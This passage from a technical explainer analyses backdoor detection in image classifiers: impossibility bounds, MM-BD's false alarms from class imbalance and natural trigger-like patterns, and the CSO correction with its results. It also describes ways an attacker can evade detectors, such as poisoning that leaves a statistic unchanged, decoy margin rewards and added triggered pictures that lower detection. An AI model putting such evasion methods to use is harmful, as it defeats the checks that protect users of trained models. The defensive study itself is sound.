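A better statistic might catch some of these backdoors, but there are limits on what any detector can guarantee. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat the problem as follows:

1. Clean examples, including their labels, come from a probability distribution *P*₀, and poisoned examples come from another distribution *P*_b.
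2. A coin toss decides whether the training set is clean. If it is not, each of its *N* examples is poisoned with probability γ.
3. Someone trains a network on the set. The detector receives the network and some additional clean examples, and guesses the result of the coin toss.
4. The detector has error α if it guesses wrong with probability at most α for every allowed pair of *P*₀ and *P*_b. Random guessing has an error of 1/2.

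The two distributions must differ for there to be anything to detect. Pichler and colleagues require a total variation distance of at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. With β = 0.001, the distributions hardly overlap, so someone who knew both could almost always tell which one a single example came from.

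The proof gives the detector more than it would have in practice, namely the training set itself and exact knowledge of *P*₀. A detector could always ignore the extra information, so if no detector succeeds with it, none can succeed without it. Pichler and colleagues prove that if the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector can guarantee an error below 1/2. If there are |*X*| possible examples, the training set must satisfy

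*N* ≥ ½ log 2α + √( ¼ (log 2α)² + (β|*X*| − 1) log(1/2α) ).

For large |*X*|, this is roughly the square root of β|*X*| log(1/2α). There are 256³⁰⁷² possible CIFAR-10 pictures. For an error of 10% and β = 0.001, the training set would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ pictures, but it has 50,000. The requirement is modest only for very small tables of data. For Iris, a classic table of flower measurements, the formula gives about 60 examples.

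A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are a billion possible pictures, all equally likely in clean data, and the attacker secretly selects a million of them and draws the whole training set from those. The total variation distance between the clean and attacked distributions is 0.999. But a defender who sees 100 examples will almost certainly see 100 different pictures in either case, since the chance of a repeat under the attack is only about 0.5%. A defender who doesn't know which million the attacker selected can't detect the attack until repeats become common, which takes about a thousand examples, the square root of a million.

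Pichler and colleagues also prove a positive result. A detector with error α exists if

α > 2|*X*| exp( −2*N*γ²(1 − β)² / |*X*|² ).

With only ten possible examples, a 10% poisoning rate, an allowed error of 10% and β = 0.001, about 27,000 training examples are enough. This result is for a detector that sees the training set and knows *P*₀, so it gives no guarantee for a defender who has only the network.

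The impossibility result is a worst-case statement and covers much more than realistic attacks. The clean data need not resemble photographs, and the definition does not require the trigger to work. The result rules out a detector that is reliable against every possible attack on every kind of data, but not one that usually detects patches in image classifiers. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific settings, but conclude that a successful detector must make assumptions, stated or unstated, about the data or the attacker.

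MM-BD needs no formula for the trigger, but it assumes ordinary training, a single target class and a response to the trigger that exceeds what clean classes produce. Confined backdoors and attackers who control training violate the last assumption, and the attack still works.

Pichler and colleagues show why a fixed statistic is risky, using a detector that reduces each training example to one number and checks whether these numbers have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows how the detector calculates the number can choose poisoned examples that leave the distribution unchanged. In their example, poisoning half of the 150 training examples moved the classifier's decision boundary, but the test gave a *p*-value of 0.24.

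### Backdoors hidden from a full inspection of the weights

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, how to construct backdoors that a defender who can only query the network may be unable to detect in any reasonable amount of time. MM-BD's defender has the network's weights, and for that case the 2022 constructions covered only networks with one hidden layer.

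In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the result to deep networks whose weights are fully visible. They prove that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors, where the first layer has *n* inputs and *m* outputs. A test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.01, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects at most 6% of the backdoors, however much computing power it uses. This limit would apply even to a version of MM-BD that calculated every maximum margin exactly.

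The theorem applies only to networks whose first layer has random weights that training never changes and far fewer outputs than inputs. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, 30 outputs would give a distance of about 0.1. The first layer of the usual CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has 65,536 outputs, and training adjusts its weights. The later layers must also keep different inputs apart to a guaranteed degree, which ReLU neurons do not do because they turn all negative numbers into zero.

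The backdoor is also of a different kind, a secret pattern that the attacker can add to an input while leaving the network's output almost unchanged. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are that close. The pattern does not send pictures to a class of the attacker's choice, so there is no target class for MM-BD to find. The theorem therefore doesn't show that someone could hide an ordinary trigger equally well in a standard image classifier.

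## Clean classes with large margins, and a correction for them

A class can also have an outlying maximum margin in a network without a backdoor, and MM-BD then raises a false alarm. In a network with a backdoor, such a clean class can hide the real target class. Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which Yang and colleagues proposed, reduces both problems but needs some clean images of every class.

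### Distinctive classes

A trigger produces a large margin partly because it looks nearly the same in every poisoned picture. A clean class can have a large margin for the same reason if its own pictures are nearly all alike. Suppose nine classes contain animals photographed from every angle, and the tenth contains a single road sign, always seen from the front. Every picture of the sign repeats the same shapes and colours, and no other class contains them, so training can produce a very strong response to them. Wang and colleagues call the extreme case an "intrinsic" backdoor and write that it is hardly distinguishable from a planted one.

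A uniform class stands out only if it is more uniform than the others. Every class in GTSRB shows a single sign design, so uniformity alone would not make one of them an outlier.

### Many more training examples

A class with many more examples than the others has an advantage from the first step of training. If a new network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, then under cross-entropy each truck picture pushes the truck logit up by 0.9, and every other picture pushes it down by 0.1. With 1,000 pictures per class, these pushes cancel. With 5,000 trucks and 1,000 pictures of each other class, the total push is 5,000 × 0.9 − 9,000 × 0.1 = 3,600 on the truck logit and 1,000 × 0.9 − 13,000 × 0.1 = −400 on the frog logit. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) proves the general version of this result.

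The advantage can last until the end of training. According to *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* (2022), ordinary training on unbalanced data gives the common classes artificially large weights in the last layer, and larger weights produce larger logits from the same features.

Wang and colleagues tested how class imbalance affects MM-BD, using clean networks trained on part of CIFAR-10. They used 1,000 pictures from each of nine classes and a larger number of trucks, which they varied. They concluded that MM-BD tolerates moderate imbalance but raises false alarms when the imbalance is severe. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training pictures per class, so their most severe imbalance can't have exceeded five to one. Many real datasets are much less balanced.

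Wang and colleagues trained each network both with and without reweighted sampling, which shows the network pictures from small classes more often so that every class appears equally often. In the example above, this would bring the initial pushes back to zero. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019) reports that retraining the last layer with balanced sampling makes the sizes of the classes' weights more similar. Reweighting should therefore reduce false alarms, and Wang and colleagues say it is common in practice. But they state their conclusion for both kinds of training together, and their 2023 paper on overfitting says that such methods don't work when the imbalance is extreme. A defender who has only the finished network also can't know whether its trainer used reweighting.

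Wang and colleagues suggest that class imbalance causes MM-BD's false alarms on GTSRB, whose largest class has about ten times as many training pictures as its smallest. MM-BD wrongly flagged 10% of their clean GTSRB networks in the main test and 3 of 20 in the appendix. The explanation is plausible, but they don't report which classes caused the alarms. The evidence for it would be much stronger if these were usually the classes with the most pictures.

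### Overtraining

Training for too long can make an existing imbalance worse. In the 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on data in which the most common class had 100 times as many pictures as the rarest. When they extended training from 200 to 1,000 passes through the data, accuracy rose on the common classes and fell on the two rarest.

They then used 50 clean pictures per class to cap the network's activations while penalizing large margins. This raised the overall accuracy of the longer-trained network from 75% to 83%. Another of their experiments suggests that excessive margins had not caused the problem, because the caps still gave 80.1% accuracy without the margin penalty, compared with 80.8% with the best penalty. The paper also doesn't report each class's maximum margin, so it provides only indirect evidence that overtraining would cause MM-BD to make errors.

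### Natural patterns that act like triggers

Some clean networks respond to small patterns much as backdoored ones do. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary networks from the internet and found 315 such patterns. One of these, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture, made a standard VGG-16 network assign about 94% of 50,000 test photographs to a single class. Tao and colleagues attribute the patterns mainly to the make-up of the training data.

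Clean networks of this kind can mislead many detectors at once. TrojAI, a US government research programme, ran a series of contests in which teams tried to identify backdoored networks. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) looked for clean networks that at least half of the teams had misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean networks in nine of the first twelve rounds.

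Reese and colleagues also searched for small patches that would fool traffic-sign networks. On some poisoned networks, the search found the attacker's trigger. Once the researchers excluded those cases, the patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned networks.

These findings are a bigger problem for detectors that reconstruct triggers than for MM-BD. A patch can change the prediction on nearly every picture while producing only a small positive margin, and neither study measured maximum margins. It is also debatable whether an alarm about such a network is false. Nobody tampered with the network, but an attacker who finds the pattern can use it just like a planted trigger.

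An earlier correction for natural patterns had a trade-off similar to that of a stricter *p*-value threshold. *EX-RAY* (Liu and Shen, 2021) added a check to ABS, the detector that looks for influential neurons. The check removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%.

### Point clouds

Intrinsic backdoors are a known problem in networks that classify point clouds, which are three-dimensional scans stored as lists of points. The attacker inserts a small group of points near the object to imitate, for example, a ball that a pedestrian is carrying. Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD on ten clean and ten backdoored networks. It detected 7 of the 10 backdoors, although the backdoors worked 99% of the time, and identified 8 of the 10 clean networks as clean. They suggest that intrinsic backdoors caused these weaker results.

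*Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* explains how such a backdoor can arise. If two classes have similar shapes, one extra point in the right place can turn most objects of one class into the other, without any attack. The paper's detector searches for the closest such place to the objects of each class, and uses two clues to separate intrinsic backdoors from planted ones:

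- The place for an intrinsic backdoor tends to be close to objects of the target class as well.
- The best place for an intrinsic backdoor tends to differ from object to object, while a planted trigger has one place that works for all of them.

The researchers compared nine backdoored networks with nine clean ones. At a threshold of 0.05, distance to the source objects alone would detect seven backdoors and cause four false alarms. With both clues added, the detector would find eight backdoors with no false alarms. MM-BD can't use these clues because they require knowing that the trigger is a group of inserted points.

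### How a clean class hides the real target

A second large margin can keep MM-BD from detecting a backdoor, even if it belongs to a clean class. In the earlier example with ten classes, suppose that deer is the real target, with a maximum margin of 30, and that the eight classes other than deer and truck have margins between 17 and 23. The result depends on truck, which is clean:

| Truck's maximum margin | *p* | Result |
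|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.00005 | Deer reported |
| 31 | 0.07 | No backdoor reported |
| 35 | 0.006 | Truck reported |

In the second row, the test misses deer just as it would miss one of two target classes. In the third row, the defender detects a problem but suspects the wrong class.

Someone who controls training can create a large margin on purpose. Wang and colleagues trained a clean CIFAR-10 network with the usual loss and a small reward for a large maximum margin on the truck class. Its accuracy was 91.42%, about the same as an ordinary network's, but MM-BD gave it a *p*-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, far lower than the 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ for the poisoned network with equal class sizes. They reply that no honest developer would train a network this way, and they are probably right. But the result shows that even a tiny *p*-value is evidence only of an unusual class, and a dishonest developer could use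 the same reward to draw attention away from the real target class.

### How CSO works

Yang and colleagues observe that a clean class gets its maximum margin only from its ordinary features, while a target class also gets some from the trigger. If the search had to avoid the ordinary features, clean classes should lose most of their margin and the target class should keep the part due to the trigger.

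To test whether deer is the target, the defender does the following:

1. Collect about ten clean pictures of deer.
2. Run them through the network up to the last convolutional layer, and record each picture's features.
3. Learn a mask, which gives every feature a weight between 0 and 1. Choose the weights so that the rest of the network can recognise a deer from the masked features but not from what the mask leaves out. Formally, this means minimising the classification loss on the masked features minus the loss on the remainder.
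4. Run MM-BD's search from random starts, but subtract a penalty when the picture's features resemble the masked deer features.
5. Record the margin that the search reaches, without the penalty.

The defender repeats this for every class and applies the same *p*-value test as before.

The penalty uses cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 if they do, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The search for deer maximises

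margin(*x*) − λ × average of max(0, cos(features of *x*, masked features of a clean deer)),

where the average covers the clean deer pictures and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 400, the value used by Yang and colleagues, an average similarity of 0.5 costs 200 units of margin.

Replacing negative similarities with zero prevents the search from raising its score by making the picture as unlike a deer as possible. When Yang and colleagues left this step out, detection of one-to-one patch backdoors fell from 96% to 70%. Each class also needs its own mask. With one mask for all classes, detection of confined patch backdoors, which the attacker has trained to have little effect beyond their source class, fell from 70% to 36%.

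### The linear case

Yang and colleagues justify the method with a linear classifier, in which the logit of class *k* is *w*(*k*)·*y*. Here *y* is the input with a 1 appended to allow for a bias. They use the largest logit instead of the largest margin, and consider only inputs of norm 1, since otherwise the logit could grow without limit.

They assume that the weights of each clean class are a sum of that class's training examples, with no negative coefficients:

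*w*(*k*) = γ₁*y*₁ + γ₂*y*₂ + …, where every γ ≥ 0.

The target class *t* has an additional term for a poisoned example *b*:

*w*(*t*) = γ₁*y*₁ + γ₂*y*₂ + … + α*b*, where α > 0.

The search for each class is now limited to inputs at right angles to all of that class's clean training examples, so that *yᵢ*·*y* = 0 for every *i*.

For a clean class, every term disappears:

*w*(*k*)·*y* = γ₁(*y*₁·*y*) + γ₂(*y*₂·*y*) + … = 0.

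For the target class, only α*b*·*y* remains. We can split α*b* into a combination of the clean target examples and a part *b*⊥ perpendicular to all of them. The first part also contributes zero, so the logit is *b*⊥·*y*. Its maximum is the length of *b*⊥, reached when *y* points in the same direction as *b*⊥.

For example, suppose truck is a distinctive clean class whose weights have length 8. The ordinary part of deer's weights has length 5, and the poisoned example adds a part of length 4 at right angles to it. Without the restriction, each class's maximum logit is the length of its weights, which is 8 for truck and √(5² + 4²) ≈ 6.4 for deer, so truck's larger value hides the backdoor in deer. With the restriction, truck scores 0 and deer scores 4.

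The result depends on some strong assumptions. One is that the poisoned example is not a combination of clean target examples, since *b*⊥ would otherwise be zero. This is reasonable when the class has few examples, but CIFAR-10 has 5,000 pictures per class and only 3,073 numbers per input, including the extra 1. That many varied pictures would probably span every direction, leaving no inputs for the search to use. CSO avoids this in practice by using only a few pictures and a penalty instead of a strict constraint.

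The assumption about the weights is also doubtful. Yang and colleagues say it holds for multiclass versions of the support vector machine and the perceptron, two classic linear classifiers. But the standard versions of both also subtract examples of other classes from a class's weights, and so does training with cross-entropy. A clean class can then score above zero by moving away from the features of other classes.

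MM-BD has a similar difficulty because it uses margins. Even if truck's logit is fixed at zero, the search can create a positive margin by pushing all the other logits below zero. The derivation therefore gives a good reason to expect clean classes to lose more margin than the target class, but in practice their margins won't fall to zero.

Finally, *b* is a whole poisoned picture. If it shows a frog with a patch, *b*⊥ contains the patch and any frog features that deer don't share. The leftover score is evidence of the poisoning, but it doesn't isolate the trigger.

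### Results

Yang and colleagues tested CSO on the difficult one-to-one backdoors in CIFAR-10, with ten clean pictures per class. The last two columns cover confined backdoors:

| Trigger | MM-BD | With CSO | MM-BD, confined | With CSO, confined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 66% | 96% | 40% | 70% |
| Single pixel | 68% | 100% | 20% | 94% |
| Blended patch | 52% | 84% | 12% | 78% |
| Chessboard | 32% | 78% | 0% | 66% |
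| Input-specific | 10% | 48% | – | – |
| Fewer colours | 0% | 36% | – | – |
| Warped | 0% | 20% | – | – |

CSO also increased the share of clean networks that passed from 86% to 96%. A looser threshold would have caught more backdoors but raised more false alarms, so the improvement in both detection and false alarms is good evidence that CSO separates the classes better. The share that passed rose from 76% to 86% on GTSRB and from 78% to 88% on 40 classes of TinyImageNet. Each figure comes from only ten networks, but the increase was ten percentage points on all three datasets. Even with CSO, the false-alarm rate is still 12% to 14% on GTSRB and TinyImageNet.

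CSO remains weak in the last three rows of the table. This may be partly because some triggers produce features resembling those of the target class, so the penalty suppresses part of the trigger too. In a late layer, pictures with the fewer-colours trigger had an average similarity of 0.63 to the target's ordinary features, compared with 0.73 for real members of the class. For input-specific triggers, the figures were 0.58 and 0.74. Resemblance doesn't explain the result for the warped trigger, whose similarity was only 0.33, about the same as the patch's 0.32.

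Detection of confined patches also remained poor in other architectures, rising from 0% to 36% in VGG-16 networks and from 0% to 20% in vision transformers. For the two attacks in which the attacker controls training and disguises the internal features, detection rose from 4% to 60% for one and from 0% to 40% for the other.

Although the linear derivation uses logits, the margin was the better statistic in the comparison described earlier. For example, it detected 70% of confined patch backdoors, compared with 46% for the logit. CSO probably leaves the trigger's suppression of other classes in place, which only the margin takes into account.

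### A trigger made of the target's own features

An attacker who knows about CSO could choose a trigger that looks like the target class. Yang and colleagues tried this with dog as the target. They took a small picture of a dog's face, cropped a random 8 by 8 piece of it for each poisoned picture, and blended the piece in at opacities from 0.2 to 0.8. Together, the pieces covered the whole face.

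At an opacity of 0.8, the triggered pictures had a similarity of 0.64 to the dog class's ordinary features, almost as high as the 0.67 for real dogs. CSO still detected 90% of these backdoors, and it detected every backdoor at opacities up to 0.5.

This is a surprisingly good result, given that the method depends on separating the trigger from the target's features. Perhaps the network also learned something that real dogs lack, such as the edges of the pasted square. But Yang and colleagues don't report how plain MM-BD did on the same networks, so it isn't clear how much CSO helped. The backdoors worked between 88% and 100% of the time, and many may have been easy to detect without CSO.

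### What the correction costs

MM-BD's main convenience is that it needs no clean pictures, and CSO gives this up. The number needed is small, but one per class is too few:

| Clean pictures per class | Clean networks passed | Patch detected | Confined patch detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain MM-BD) | 86% | 66% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 84% | 44% |
| 5 | 92% | 96% | 68% |
| 10 | 96% | 96% | 70% |
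| 100 | 100% | 96% | 72% |

With a single picture, CSO caused about twice as many false alarms as plain MM-BD. The mask probably fits that one picture and misses other features of the class, so some clean classes keep much more of their margin than others.

CSO still detected 90% of patch backdoors when 30% of the pictures had the wrong label, and blurring the pictures or changing their colours made almost no difference. But Yang and colleagues don't report how many false alarms CSO raised in these tests. Their clean pictures also came from the network's own training set, which a real defender doesn't have. Pictures from a different camera or country might match the network's features less well.

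A defender with clean pictures could also use PT-RED. With 100 pictures per class, it detected 90% of the confined chessboard backdoors, compared with 66% for MM-BD with CSO, but it passed only 62% of clean networks.

The defender also has to choose λ. At 100, the corrected method detected 70% of patch backdoors and passed 84% of clean networks, close to plain MM-BD's results. Values from 400 to 800 worked well, although false alarms rose from 4% to 10% at 800. The right value depends on the scale of the logits. If a network's logits were twice as large, its margins would double but the cosine similarities would not change, so the same λ would have half as much effect. Plain MM-BD doesn't have this problem. Yang and colleagues chose λ to roughly balance the margin and the penalty, and a defender could do the same for each new network.

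The search is still non-convex, and the penalty adds another function of a deep network to its objective. As with plain MM-BD, many of the detection rates are not multiples of 10%, so some verdicts still depended on the random seed. Learning the mask is also non-convex, so a poor mask for one class could distort the comparison even if every search found its global maximum.

An attacker can also make CSO less effective by adding correctly labelled pictures that contain the trigger. About 150 of them in the training set of 50,000 lowered CSO's detection rate for one-to-one patch backdoors from 96% to 46%, and the backdoor still worked 89% of the time.
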